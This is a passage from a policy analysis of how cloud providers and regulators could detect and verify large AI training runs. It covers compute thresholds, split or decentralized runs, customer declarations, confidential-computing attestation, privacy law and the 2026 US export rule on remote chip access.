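### Developers that own their data centres

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formed when xAI merged with SpaceX in early 2026) mostly train on their own or their parent company's chips. The staff who run those data centres can measure more than a cloud provider could, since they may also be able to read the code. But a regulator who uses their measurements relies on the developer's own report, which cloud providers were supposed to check.

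Heim and colleagues wanted their scheme to cover companies that train models on their own compute too, so that a developer could not escape the rules by classifying its compute use as internal. That would close a legal gap, but there would still be no independent party observing the training run.

The research institute Epoch AI has estimated how much computing power the leading developers own and rent. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) expresses each developer's capacity as the number of H100s that would have the same combined peak rate.

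| Developer | Capacity at end of 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Mostly Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Its own |

OpenAI and Anthropic account for 48 per cent of the total, and their cloud partners own nearly all of that hardware, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Meta's rentals add one or two percentage points. At the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, however, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share could be as low as 30 per cent or as high as 64.

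Outside providers therefore host about half of the five developers' computing, but their share of training is harder to determine because these figures include inference and research. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 computing to serve users and the rest for research and development. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs. If Google devotes a larger share of its computing to training than OpenAI does, outside providers host less than half of the five developers' training. The table also leaves out Chinese developers, although Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the computing power of the leading AI chips.

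Deals made in 2026 could raise or lower the rented share. The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* reports that Anthropic is taking all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre with about 220,000 Nvidia chips. If each counts as one H100, that raises the rented share to about 51 per cent. But Anthropic also planned to buy a large number of Google's TPU chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and cloud providers may have no record of how a developer uses chips it runs itself.

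### One developer, several clouds

Even if a developer rents from several clouds, one provider may see a large run in full, because a single site can be big enough to hold it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had the equivalent of 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025, and presumes that Anthropic was its only or main user. At 34 per cent utilisation in 16-bit, that many H100s would perform 10^26 operations in about a week, and Amazon could observe the entire run.

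Amazon might still miss other work that counts towards the same model. Anthropic also rents from Google, and Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI and CoreWeave as suppliers Anthropic added in 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* describes Amazon as Anthropic's primary training partner, but says Anthropic uses a mix of Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips for training and inference. A developer with several suppliers might well pre-train on one company's hardware and generate training data on another's.

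Suppose the customer in the last section had split its work between two providers. One would have hosted the final pre-training run, with 7 × 10^24 operations, and the other would have hosted the synthetic data generation and reinforcement learning, with 4 × 10^24. The total as the European Commission counts it would still be 1.1 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but neither provider would have seen enough of that total to cross the threshold. The second provider would also have correctly classified 90 per cent of the operations it hosted as inference.

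### Resold and leased hardware

Sometimes the company that owns the chips does not know who is using them. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia hardware, got 45 per cent of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 from one customer and 20 per cent from another. Epoch AI thinks these are almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft is also one of OpenAI's main cloud providers, so OpenAI could be using CoreWeave's chips both directly and through Microsoft, though the revenue figures do not show whether it does.

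When one cloud company leases hardware from another, each holds part of the evidence about a training run. The owner can meter the power and perhaps the network, but its customer is the other cloud company. The lessee knows which developer is using the machines, but may depend on the owner for measurements. If a regulator asked CoreWeave who was renting a cluster, CoreWeave could truthfully answer "Microsoft" without identifying the developer.

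Requiring resellers to report, as in the 2024 proposal, would help only if the rules also specified which company counts the hours. Otherwise, both companies could report the same chips, and a regulator who added the reports together would double the customer's total. Each company could also leave the reporting to the other, in which case none of the hours would be counted.

A developer that leases a whole data centre, as Anthropic is doing with Colossus 1, is easy to identify, but what the owner can measure depends on the lease. If the tenant runs all the software, the owner may learn no more than a provider of bare-metal machines would.

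### Training across distant sites

A provider that owns every site can split a training run across distant data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 across nearby data centre buildings, and that Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI also designed a network of 23 sites along 4,800 kilometres of dedicated optical fibre. It calculated that communication between the sites would add at most five days to a 100-day run, and less than 1 per cent to the cost of building the data centres.

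A company that owned all 23 sites could add up its records. If the sites belonged to different companies, each would see only its own share of the operations, though heavy traffic on a dedicated line would strongly suggest that the work continued elsewhere.

Groups without such data centres have begun to pool machines over the ordinary internet. Each participant trains a copy of the model separately for a while, then shares a compressed record of the changes. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe training a 72-billion-parameter model this way on about 1.1 trillion tokens. They call it the largest run of its kind. At six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. That is about one twentieth of 10^25 and one two-hundredth of 10^26, but well above the European Commission's 10^23 level for general-purpose models.

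Each participant was expected to bring at least eight B200s. Eight B200s running in 16-bit at 34 per cent utilisation for 90 days would perform about 4.8 × 10^22 operations, a tenth of the total. A provider renting out those eight chips would have seen an ordinary small customer. The participants exchanged their updates through Cloudflare's storage service, so Cloudflare held files from across the run but did not host the training. The group coordinated the run openly on a public blockchain, so nobody had to detect it.

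The claim that Covenant-72B is the largest decentralized training run comes from its developers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) had already estimated the largest such runs at between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, and the top of that range is slightly above the figure for Covenant-72B. Both estimates are far below 10^25. Most other decentralized runs are smaller still, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, calls the results promising but preliminary, particularly for models of a few billion parameters.

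These methods do not seem to ruin the model. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. Epoch AI reports that with one method, going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. A developer using that method would need more operations to reach the same performance, so its model would be somewhat weaker when it crossed a compute threshold.

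Epoch AI found that internet-based training runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models, and does not expect them to catch up this decade. But they could reach a fixed compute threshold much sooner. Epoch AI estimates that their compute has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. If that growth continued from Covenant-72B, an internet-based run would reach 10^25 operations in about a year and 10^26 in under two. However, the trend began with tiny runs, and Epoch AI is mainly unsure whether these networks can gather enough hardware. For comparison, it calculates that Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at its peak speed.

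### Providers with a stake in the answer

Even a provider that hosts a complete run may have reasons to report it badly. Google rents chips to Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, Anthropic's filing for its stock market launch in October 2026 describes its cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and has an economic stake of about 9 per cent.

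A cloud provider that has invested in a customer loses money if a report delays a valuable model, so it might give the customer the benefit of every doubt. Rental income is a weaker motive for leniency than it seems. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through 2036 and $114.5 billion with Google through 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. A delayed run would not reduce those minimum payments, though it might make the next contract smaller.

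A provider that competes with its customer might instead be tempted to report the customer too readily, or to use what it learns about the size and timing of the customer's training in its own plans. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that its reliance on a few partners "could give rise to conflicts of interest" and affect its access to computing. The filing lists possible risks for investors, and neither news report describes a provider misusing a customer's data.

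In 2024, Heim and colleagues noted the competition concerns about these partnerships, but expected oversight to have a limited effect on competition because it would cover few providers and customers. That seems optimistic now that the few companies involved are often one another's suppliers, investors and rivals. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring the developer and the provider to report separately and investigating any difference. This would work poorly if both had the same reason to report a low figure, and it would not work if they were the same company.

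### Joining the partial views

Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that providers could combine their records well enough to catch compute structuring, their term for deliberately splitting a run to stay under a threshold. The same records would also help with the innocent gaps described above. Their argument depends on assumptions about providers and customers, and they did not test it on any provider's records.

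Pooling providers' compute totals would add little about the largest developers. At 34 per cent utilisation in 16-bit, OpenAI's estimated capacity would perform 10^26 operations in about two days, so it is already clear that OpenAI could cross the threshold. A combined total is more useful for a customer whose compute budget is below the threshold at each provider but above it overall. The total would only give an upper limit on the size of a training run, so someone would still have to question the customer. Seferis and Fist accept this, and prefer some unnecessary inspections to a missed run.

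Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training. Epoch AI's data partly supports this: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the AI computing power it tracks at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. But Epoch AI put the world's stock at about 15.7 million H100 equivalents in late 2025, so the other owners would have had roughly 4.6 million. A 90-day run of 10^26 operations needs about 38,000, and one of 10^25 needs only 3,800. The assumption may just about hold for the very largest runs, but it almost certainly fails at the EU's threshold of 10^25. Seferis and Fist say the precise number of providers is unimportant, which is fair provided that every capable company takes part, but that becomes harder to arrange as the number grows.

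The assumption that providers can record the necessary data on each workload is more plausible, since much of the data already exists. The pooled data also needs a common format, with the same definition of an operation across Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, a note of whether utilisation was measured or assumed, and a way to tell when two companies are reporting the same leased machines.

Customer identity checks are only partly in place. Seferis and Fist write that cloud providers already have to verify their customers, but the US rule that would have required this for foreign customers remained a proposal. Less familiar companies that rent through subsidiaries or resellers are harder to identify than Anthropic or OpenAI. Two providers must recognise such a company as the same customer before anyone can add up the compute it used at each.

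Seferis and Fist concede that their assumption about pooled reports was only partially met. They expect the main obstacles to be political, since the US, the EU and China would have to cooperate. They suggest replacing legal names with customer identifiers, and think providers might exchange information voluntarily before any regulator exists. Customers seem unlikely to be satisfied with voluntary exchange if their competitors are among the companies receiving the data. A public body that collected the reports and kept them from the other providers would avoid that problem.

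Their confidence about distributed training now looks less justified. They judged that sites working on one frontier model would have to exchange enough data for providers to notice, and named training with almost no exchange as the one case their approach could not handle. The experiments they cited involved models of at most a billion parameters. Covenant-72B is 72 times larger but still far from the frontier, so their judgement remains untested at frontier scale.

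Finally, they assume that a developer will want to finish training within about 18 months. This is generous for a single run, because Epoch AI sees economic reasons to expect that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. Seferis and Fist regard a run stretched to three years or more as effectively safe, because frontier models will have advanced by then. But a legal threshold still applies after that time, and later updates count under the European Commission's rules. A model could therefore cross the EU's threshold years after its first training run, so the pool would need to keep its records for as long as the developer keeps updating the model.

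## What may a provider inspect, and what can a customer declare or prove?

Pooled records can contain only what each provider may lawfully collect and share. Providers already collect much of the data they would need to question a customer about a training run. They are less free to share that data with a government, and only the customer can supply the facts missing from it.

### What providers may look at

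A provider holds billing records, telemetry and the customer's content (code, data and models). Heim and colleagues drew on the privacy policies that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and three smaller providers had in early 2024. These providers used their records for billing and maintenance, and also to market services, detect fraud and meet legal obligations. They shared some records with other companies to prevent fraud, and with governments that made an enforceable request. A contract for a large cluster may set stricter terms.

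Providers' terms put customer content off limits except in a few cases, and providers typically also audit their employees' access to it.

It is less clear whether providers may use telemetry, because they collect it for maintenance, and checking customers for a regulator would be a new purpose. Heim and colleagues say that providers would have to explain in their terms of service how they collect, store and use these readings, but expect this to need little change to existing policies. That is more plausible for collecting the data than for using it, because a customer who lets a provider monitor power draw for repairs has not obviously agreed to be reported on the basis of a classifier's output. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mostly protect individuals, so the contract matters more for a company training a large model.

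### Can telemetry give away trade secrets?

Telemetry can reveal things a developer would rather keep private. The classifiers described earlier could usually use a few chip readings to identify which of 26 types of AI model was running. Traffic between nodes can show how a developer divides a model among chips, which is part of the skill of training large models.

Even the total number of operations can reveal information useful to a provider that also develops AI. Suppose a provider measures a run at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and the developer later releases the 405-billion-parameter model without disclosing how much data it used. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, the provider can estimate that the model was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

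Finer measurements could reveal more. Asad and Grunseid explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) that Nvidia's confidential mode disables detailed profiling and restricts precise timers because both could leak protected information.

A provider could limit the risk by storing only a classifier's result and a daily total of operations, deleting the second-by-second readings, and barring staff who work on its own models from seeing any of this data. Deleting the readings would leave it with less evidence if a customer later disputed the result.

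### The Stored Communications Act

The law may bar a provider from telling the government that a customer has crossed a threshold, even when the provider is certain of it. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a US non-profit that works on digital privacy, told Commerce that its 2024 proposal would compel providers to violate the Stored Communications Act. Salgado and Litt (2024) had made the same argument six days earlier in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*. Salgado is a former director of law enforcement and information security at Google, and Litt is a former general counsel to the US Director of National Intelligence.

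The 1986 Act protects the customer records of companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public. Commerce's definition of IaaS covers nearly the same companies. Companies covered by the Act may not give customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant, unless an exception applies, such as the customer's consent or an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The proposed report would have included the customer's name, address and means of payment, all of which the Act protects.

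Commerce relied partly on emergency powers that Congress gave the president in the 1970s. Salgado and Litt answer that a general law does not normally override a later, more specific one. They add that Congress could have written an exception for presidential emergencies into the Act but did not.

SIIA (2024) and BSA, two software trade associations, also raised the conflict, as did the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service*. Salgado and Litt found nothing in the proposal that acknowledged the conflict. Agencies normally answer such objections when they issue a final rule, but Commerce does not appear to have issued one.

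The objection looks strong for ordinary cloud services but may be weaker for an owner that leases a whole data centre to one developer, since that is arguably not a service "to the public". A provider might also write consent into its contracts. The Center says the consent exception doesn't apply to the proposal, but doesn't discuss whether consent would count if customers had to give it in order to rent.

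The Act restricts what providers disclose but does not stop them from detecting training runs. The Center accepts that the proposal's record-keeping duties do not conflict with the Act, though it worries that hackers could steal the copies of passports and other documents that providers would keep. The government can still obtain records with a subpoena in a criminal investigation, or with an administrative subpoena where available. A regulator could therefore require developers to report their own runs and demand a provider's records when it doubted a report. But it would need some reason to ask, and if the objection is right, a provider that discovered a secret run could not volunteer the customer's details.

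### Asking the customer

A provider can ask its customers what they are doing without disclosing anything itself. In CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), several technology trade associations argued that the reporting rule was impractical because providers do not readily have the information it required. Customers usually have that information. Heim and colleagues suggest a procedure that combines customers' statements with measurements.

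1. **List the relevant hardware.** The provider works out which of its clusters could train a large model at a reasonable cost and speed. Providers tend to specialise, so the list may be short. For a threshold of 10^25 operations and 90-day rentals, a cautious provider would include anything above about 650 H100s, the number that could just reach it at the peak 8-bit rate.

2. **Record examples.** It runs or simulates known workloads on each type of cluster and uses the readings to set simple limits or train a classifier.

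3. **Verify the customer.** Anyone who wants a listed cluster has to prove who they are. Banks sometimes commission intelligence reports on the owners of high-risk customers, and Heim and colleagues think similar checks may be necessary when a well-funded customer is hiding its identity. There would be few enough customers of this size to make that practical.

4. **Obtain a declaration.** The customer states what it will use the cluster for.

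5. **Compare and follow up.** The provider checks the declaration against its measurements, and investigates if they disagree or if the classifier is unsure.

The declaration is most useful where measurements are weakest. It should say how many models the customer will train, how many operations each will take, and whether any of them starts from existing weights. It should also cover any private synthetic data and any work on the same models at other providers. A provider can check few of these answers directly. But a specific answer is easier to test than no answer, and a customer that lies has broken its contract even if the provider can't establish exactly what it trained.

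### Ten small models or one large one?

Suppose a provider must identify any single model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A customer rents 4,000 H100s for 90 days and declares that it will train ten models at the same time, each on 400 chips. At 34 per cent utilisation, each model would use about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. If the customer instead used all 4,000 chips to train one model, that model would use 1.05 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold.

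The rental is therefore consistent with both explanations, but the traffic among the 500 nodes that hold the chips should differ. If the declaration is true, the nodes should form ten groups of 50, with heavy traffic inside each group and little between groups. If the customer is training one model, all 500 nodes should exchange results regularly.

Hardware failures provide another way to test whether the customer is training ten separate models or one. If failures are proportional to the number of chips, the rate Erben and colleagues expect in larger clusters implies about one failure every 12.5 hours here, or around 170 over the rental. With ten models, a failure should interrupt 400 chips while the other 3,600 keep running. With one model, all 4,000 would usually have to wait, and the provider could see power use drop.

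Suppose the provider finds that all 500 nodes have been exchanging data for weeks. This contradicts the declaration, but the customer may simply have changed its plans and trained the ten models one after another, using all 4,000 chips for nine days each.

If a customer says it trained ten models in turn rather than one in a long run, breaks in the cluster's activity every nine days would not prove it, so the provider should ask for the training logs. A new model makes large errors at first and improves quickly, so the logs for ten models should show ten error curves that start high and fall. One long run would normally produce a single curve. A dishonest customer could forge the logs, but the forged logs would have to match the times at which the provider saw the cluster stop and start.

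Ten separate groups could still be training one model. Covenant-72B's developers trained copies of a model separately and combined the changes at intervals. A provider should therefore also look for occasional large transfers between the groups, or through shared storage.

### When to ask and when to report

A mismatch should lead to a question before it leads to a report. The following responses would suit the customer in the example.

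| What the provider knows | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The rental is large enough for one model to cross the threshold | Ask for a declaration |
| The measurements fit the declaration | Keep the records and check again later |
| All 500 nodes are working together | Ask for an explanation and the logs |
| The logs show ten runs, at times that match the measurements | Correct the declaration |
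| The customer refuses to explain, and the measured total is near the threshold | Warn the customer and consider withholding any extension |
| The measured total is above the threshold, the work is training, and the evidence points to one model | Report, if the law allows it |

The estimated total in this example is only 5 per cent above the threshold, so the provider would need to measure utilisation before reporting anything. If utilisation were 30 per cent instead of 34, the whole cluster would perform 9.2 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold even if they all went into training a single model.

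Heim and colleagues suggest that providers might report only when they have "reasonable grounds to suspect" a violation. That could be a lower standard than Commerce's definition of knowledge, which refers to a high probability. A customer's refusal to answer might be reasonable grounds for suspicion, but it is weak evidence that a violation is highly probable, because honest developers also have secrets to protect.

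They also suggest that a provider could limit a customer's computing while it investigates. At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assume, stopping 4,000 chips would waste $480,000 of rented time a day. A provider should have stronger evidence than an ambiguous traffic pattern before it stops a customer's chips.

### How a customer could prove its total

Logs are only as trustworthy as the customer that supplies them. Confidential computing could let a customer give stronger evidence without showing its code or data. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that isolates a program from everyone else with control over the machine, including the cloud provider. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it loaded. A proof of training compute could work like this:

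1. The developer and a verifier, such as the provider or a regulator, agree on a small metering program that both have inspected.
2. The cluster loads the metering program and the developer's training code into the protected environment. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the metering program, a short number that would change if anyone altered it, and signs the fingerprint with a key that the verifier can trace to the chip's manufacturer.
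3. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the fingerprint matches the agreed program.
4. The metering program counts the operations during training and signs the total. The verifier receives that number but not the code or data.

The same method could help establish which runs belong to one model. The metering program could sign fingerprints of the weights at the start and end of each run. If a second run started with the weights that the first run produced, its starting fingerprint would match the first run's final one. But a customer could avoid a match by changing a single weight, so it would have to prove that each new model started from random weights.

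A customer might also be able to use hardware to prove how it arranged its chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest encrypting the connections between accelerators to help verify which of them worked together. In the example, this could show that the chips worked as ten groups of 400 rather than one group of 4,000.

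Proving that a customer did *not* train a large model is harder, because a signed total for one small run does not cover the customer's other runs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that a developer verify all its workloads and show that their operations add up to the capacity of its data centres. However, chips run below their peak speed, so even accurate totals would fall short of that capacity. In the example, ten accurate totals would come to 1.05 × 10^25 operations, while the chips' 16-bit peak would allow 3.1 × 10^25, a difference of about twice the threshold. The customer would therefore have to account for every chip-hour as well as every operation, or someone would have to work out how fast its software should have run.

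A verifier could also repeat part of the training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) gives an algorithm for doing this inside protected hardware. It loads saved parameters for a few layers of the model, checks their fingerprints against the training record, repeats some steps, and rejects the record if the results differ by more than a set tolerance. This would be a good defence against forged logs, but it would not by itself reveal a run the customer had left out of the record.

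### What the provider would no longer see

Confidential computing protects customers from the provider that is supposed to monitor them. On Nvidia's systems, the software that controls the accelerators runs inside the customer's protected environment, so the provider would probably lose any readings that depend on that software, including those the best classifiers rely on. The provider could ask the customer to pass on these readings, but would then need an attestation that nobody had changed them.

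The provider would still have its billing records, so it could calculate the customer's compute budget as before. It could also meter power from outside. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode left energy use unchanged or slightly lower, because the chips sometimes waited longer for data. Encryption hides what the nodes send one another but should not hide how much they send or when, so the provider in the example could probably still tell ten groups from one.

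A customer that turned on confidential computing and attested nothing would be harder to check than one using ordinary machines. A provider could reasonably ask such a customer for an attested total of its compute once its compute budget exceeded the threshold, but someone would first have to offer a working way to produce that total.

### What works in 2026

Confidential computing works, and companies sell it. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offered virtual machines with protected processors, and that Microsoft had begun to offer protected Nvidia accelerators. For running finished models, Microsoft has a service that publishes the model and software versions it has approved, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*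 (2026). But *Beyond Training* found that none of the four AI vendors it examined offered Nvidia's protection through the interfaces customers use to reach the vendors' models.

Encrypted training also works on a small scale, though the overhead varies widely. Asad and Grunseid ran the same workloads with and without protection on one machine with eight B200s. Protection added an overhead of about 1 to 3 per cent for well-configured inference and 10 to 13 per cent for training. Both work for Confidential.ai, which sells the technology, and they tested its speed but not its security. If the training overhead were the same for a run of 10^26 operations, it would add roughly $7 million to $10 million to Heim and Koessler's cost estimate of $70 million.

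Lee and colleagues got far worse results. On four accelerators, protected training took 8.68 times as long on average, and one language model, GPT-2-XL, took 41.6 times as long. The accelerators passed many small messages around a ring, and each had to encrypt what it sent and decrypt what it received. Combining the messages into larger ones cut the slowdown for GPT-2-XL to about threefold. The two experiments used different models and software, so the gap does not show how much the technology improved in a year. In 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* still described the overhead as substantial, especially for training.

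Neither experiment measured a cluster of many nodes. Asad and Grunseid explain that traffic between nodes is harder to protect efficiently, but don't measure the overhead. The customer in the example has 500 nodes, so these results don't show how much protection would slow its run.

The tools for proving facts about training are less developed. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a prototype that trains a model and signs a record of the training. The prototype handles classification and regression on tables and images, not large language models, and the developer has to submit its model and data to it. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a way to run a safety test on an encrypted model and certify the result, which could help a regulator but would not count training operations.

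An attested total for a large training run is still only a design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists it among the things a developer might one day prove, and describes Nvidia's H100 as the most relevant existing hardware because the protection is on the accelerator itself. One unsolved problem is that the developer's secret code might do work that the metering program fails to recognise. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes checking disguised code among the open research problems, along with detecting data designed to fool a partial repeat of the training.

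Physical tampering is also a problem, especially when the developer owns the chips. A cloud customer can't easily open the provider's servers, but a developer with its own data centre can open its own, so its attestations would be worth less unless the hardware resisted tampering. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explores designs with a separate processor to enforce the rules and a secure enclosure around the hardware. O'Gara and colleagues also consider secure meters and counters that can only increase, but say that protection against well-funded attackers needs further research.

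Baker and colleagues conclude that checks based on chips, network taps or power sensors can probably be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress. They want methods that would work against a government determined to cheat, but a provider checking a commercial customer could accept a lower standard. They consider whistleblower programmes the most ready option, although success would depend on how many people knew and how loyal they were. In the example, almost any engineer on the customer's training team would know whether the 4,000 chips were training ten models or one.

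## Can a rule count rented capacity instead of a run's operations?

A law can base a duty on computing capacity, which a provider knows before any customer runs a program. Such a law doesn't have to depend on whether 4,000 chips trained one model or ten. The United States used capacity this way in a 2023 order about large clusters and again in an export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

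### The cluster line of 2023

Order 14110 required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second (about 101,000 H100s) to report its location and total capacity. The rule covered only clusters whose machines were in one data centre, on a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. An owner could tell from its purchase records whether its cluster was that large.

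The line was too high to work as a check on the order's other threshold, 10^26 operations for one model. About 38,000 H100s can cross that threshold in 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation, and a cluster of that size has less than two-fifths of the capacity at which owners had to report. The developer would still have had to report the model, but the government would have had no cluster report to compare it with.

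The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in January 2025, set thresholds for both training operations and chip capacity. It controlled exports of closed-weight models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with 10^26 operations or more, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). The rule also limited how much chip capacity a customer could receive without a licence. In May 2025, the Bureau said it would not enforce the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the Bureau removed the control on model weights in November 2026, in the same document that introduced a new capacity trigger.

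### How much is 12 million TPP?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds section 744.24 to the US export regulations. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, companies from listed countries access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP".

Total processing performance (TPP) is the measure of a chip's capacity in US export controls. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula: twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, times the bit length of the numbers. Each step is one multiplication and one addition, so doubling the rate gives ordinary operations per second, which the formula counts in trillions. For an H100 working in 16-bit:

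**989.5 × 16 = 15,832**

The chip is twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, but the numbers are half as long, so TPP is the same (1,979 × 8 = 15,832). Choosing between these two formats can double an estimate of operations, but it doesn't affect TPP.

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. At 15,832 per H100, an aggregate TPP of 12 million equals just under 758 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. National Law Review makes the same conversion for other hardware, including an AMD chip.

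| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

TPP leaves out memory, so the H200 has the same rating as the H100 although it is better at running a chatbot.

A trigger of 12 million TPP is low for training. In 16-bit, it equals a peak of 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, less than a hundredth of the 2023 cluster threshold. At 34 per cent utilisation, about 760 H100s would take the following times to reach the operation totals that appear in law.

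| Total operations | Time for 760 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10^23 | 4.5 days |
| 10^25 | 15 months |
| 10^26 | 12 years |

In a 90-day run, those chips would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the EU's threshold. Together they would draw only about half a megawatt, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers. In May 2025, according to National Law Review, the Bureau told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts.

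The trigger also appears to set no minimum duration. A customer that rents 800 H100s for a weekend has the same aggregate TPP as one that keeps them for three years.

### Whose capacity counts

The rule covers companies headquartered in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia and Iran. It also covers any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. So the rule covers a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary, wherever its staff work.

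Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule does not clearly resolve whether an operator has to add up the capacity it rents to different companies on the list. Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s in one data centre. Each has access to about 4.7 million TPP, well below the trigger, but together they have 14.2 million. A cautious operator would add the three rentals together.

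The operator has to add up capacity across "linked data centers", which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes as sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. The 2023 order covered only machines in a single building, so an owner could have stayed below its threshold by splitting a cluster between two sites. The new definition prevents this, but it could also cover much of an ordinary cloud, since providers commonly connect their sites this way. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider separating the computing they provide to companies on the list from what they provide to everyone else.

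A customer can still split its rentals between companies. If it takes 500 H100s from each of two providers whose sites aren't connected, each provides 7.9 million TPP and neither reaches the trigger. Someone would have to pool the providers' records to find the total of 15.8 million, just as they would if the rule counted operations.

### Who needs the licence?

Law firms describe the duty differently. Katten presents it mainly as one on whoever supplies the chips, while Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes a control on operators of data centres outside the United States. The rule's preamble supports both descriptions, because the duty falls on different companies at different times.

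Suppose a data centre in Japan buys 5,000 H100s to serve Japanese customers. The seller needs no licence under section 744.24. A year later, the operator decides to rent 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese company, which would give that company access to 15.8 million TPP. The Bureau treats this change of use as a transfer within the country, even though no chip moves, so the operator must get a licence first. The seller would have needed a licence if it had known of the plan at the time of sale.

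The Bureau of Industry and Security says the duty after the sale falls on the owner, the operator or any "other party making the transfer". A cloud provider that leases chips in someone else's building could presumably be that party. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule makes no exception for data centres abroad that US companies operate. An operator also can't avoid the rule by buying foreign-made servers, because the US chips inside them still count.

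The accounts also seem to differ over whether section 744.24 covers data centres in the United States. The better reading is that it does not. The licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a country, and National Law Review points out that the export regulations define such a transfer as taking place in a foreign country. A chip that goes from a US factory to a US data centre has not been exported. Katten writes that the rule applies to a data centre "anywhere in the world", the regulation refers to "any destination worldwide", and the preamble describes the control as covering data centres "wherever located". But the preamble gives the aim as preventing the misuse of computing power in foreign data centres.

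A Chinese company could therefore rent 10,000 H100s in Texas without triggering section 744.24, even though renting 760 in Japan would trigger it. The 2024 proposal would have covered large training runs by foreign customers on US machines, but Commerce does not appear to have finalized it.

### What a supplier has to ask

The supplier needs a licence only if it has knowledge of the restricted use, which again includes awareness of a high probability. Unlike the 2024 proposal, the new rule explicitly requires a supplier to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly, before it can claim ignorance. According to the preamble, as quoted by National Law Review, this is to stop companies avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

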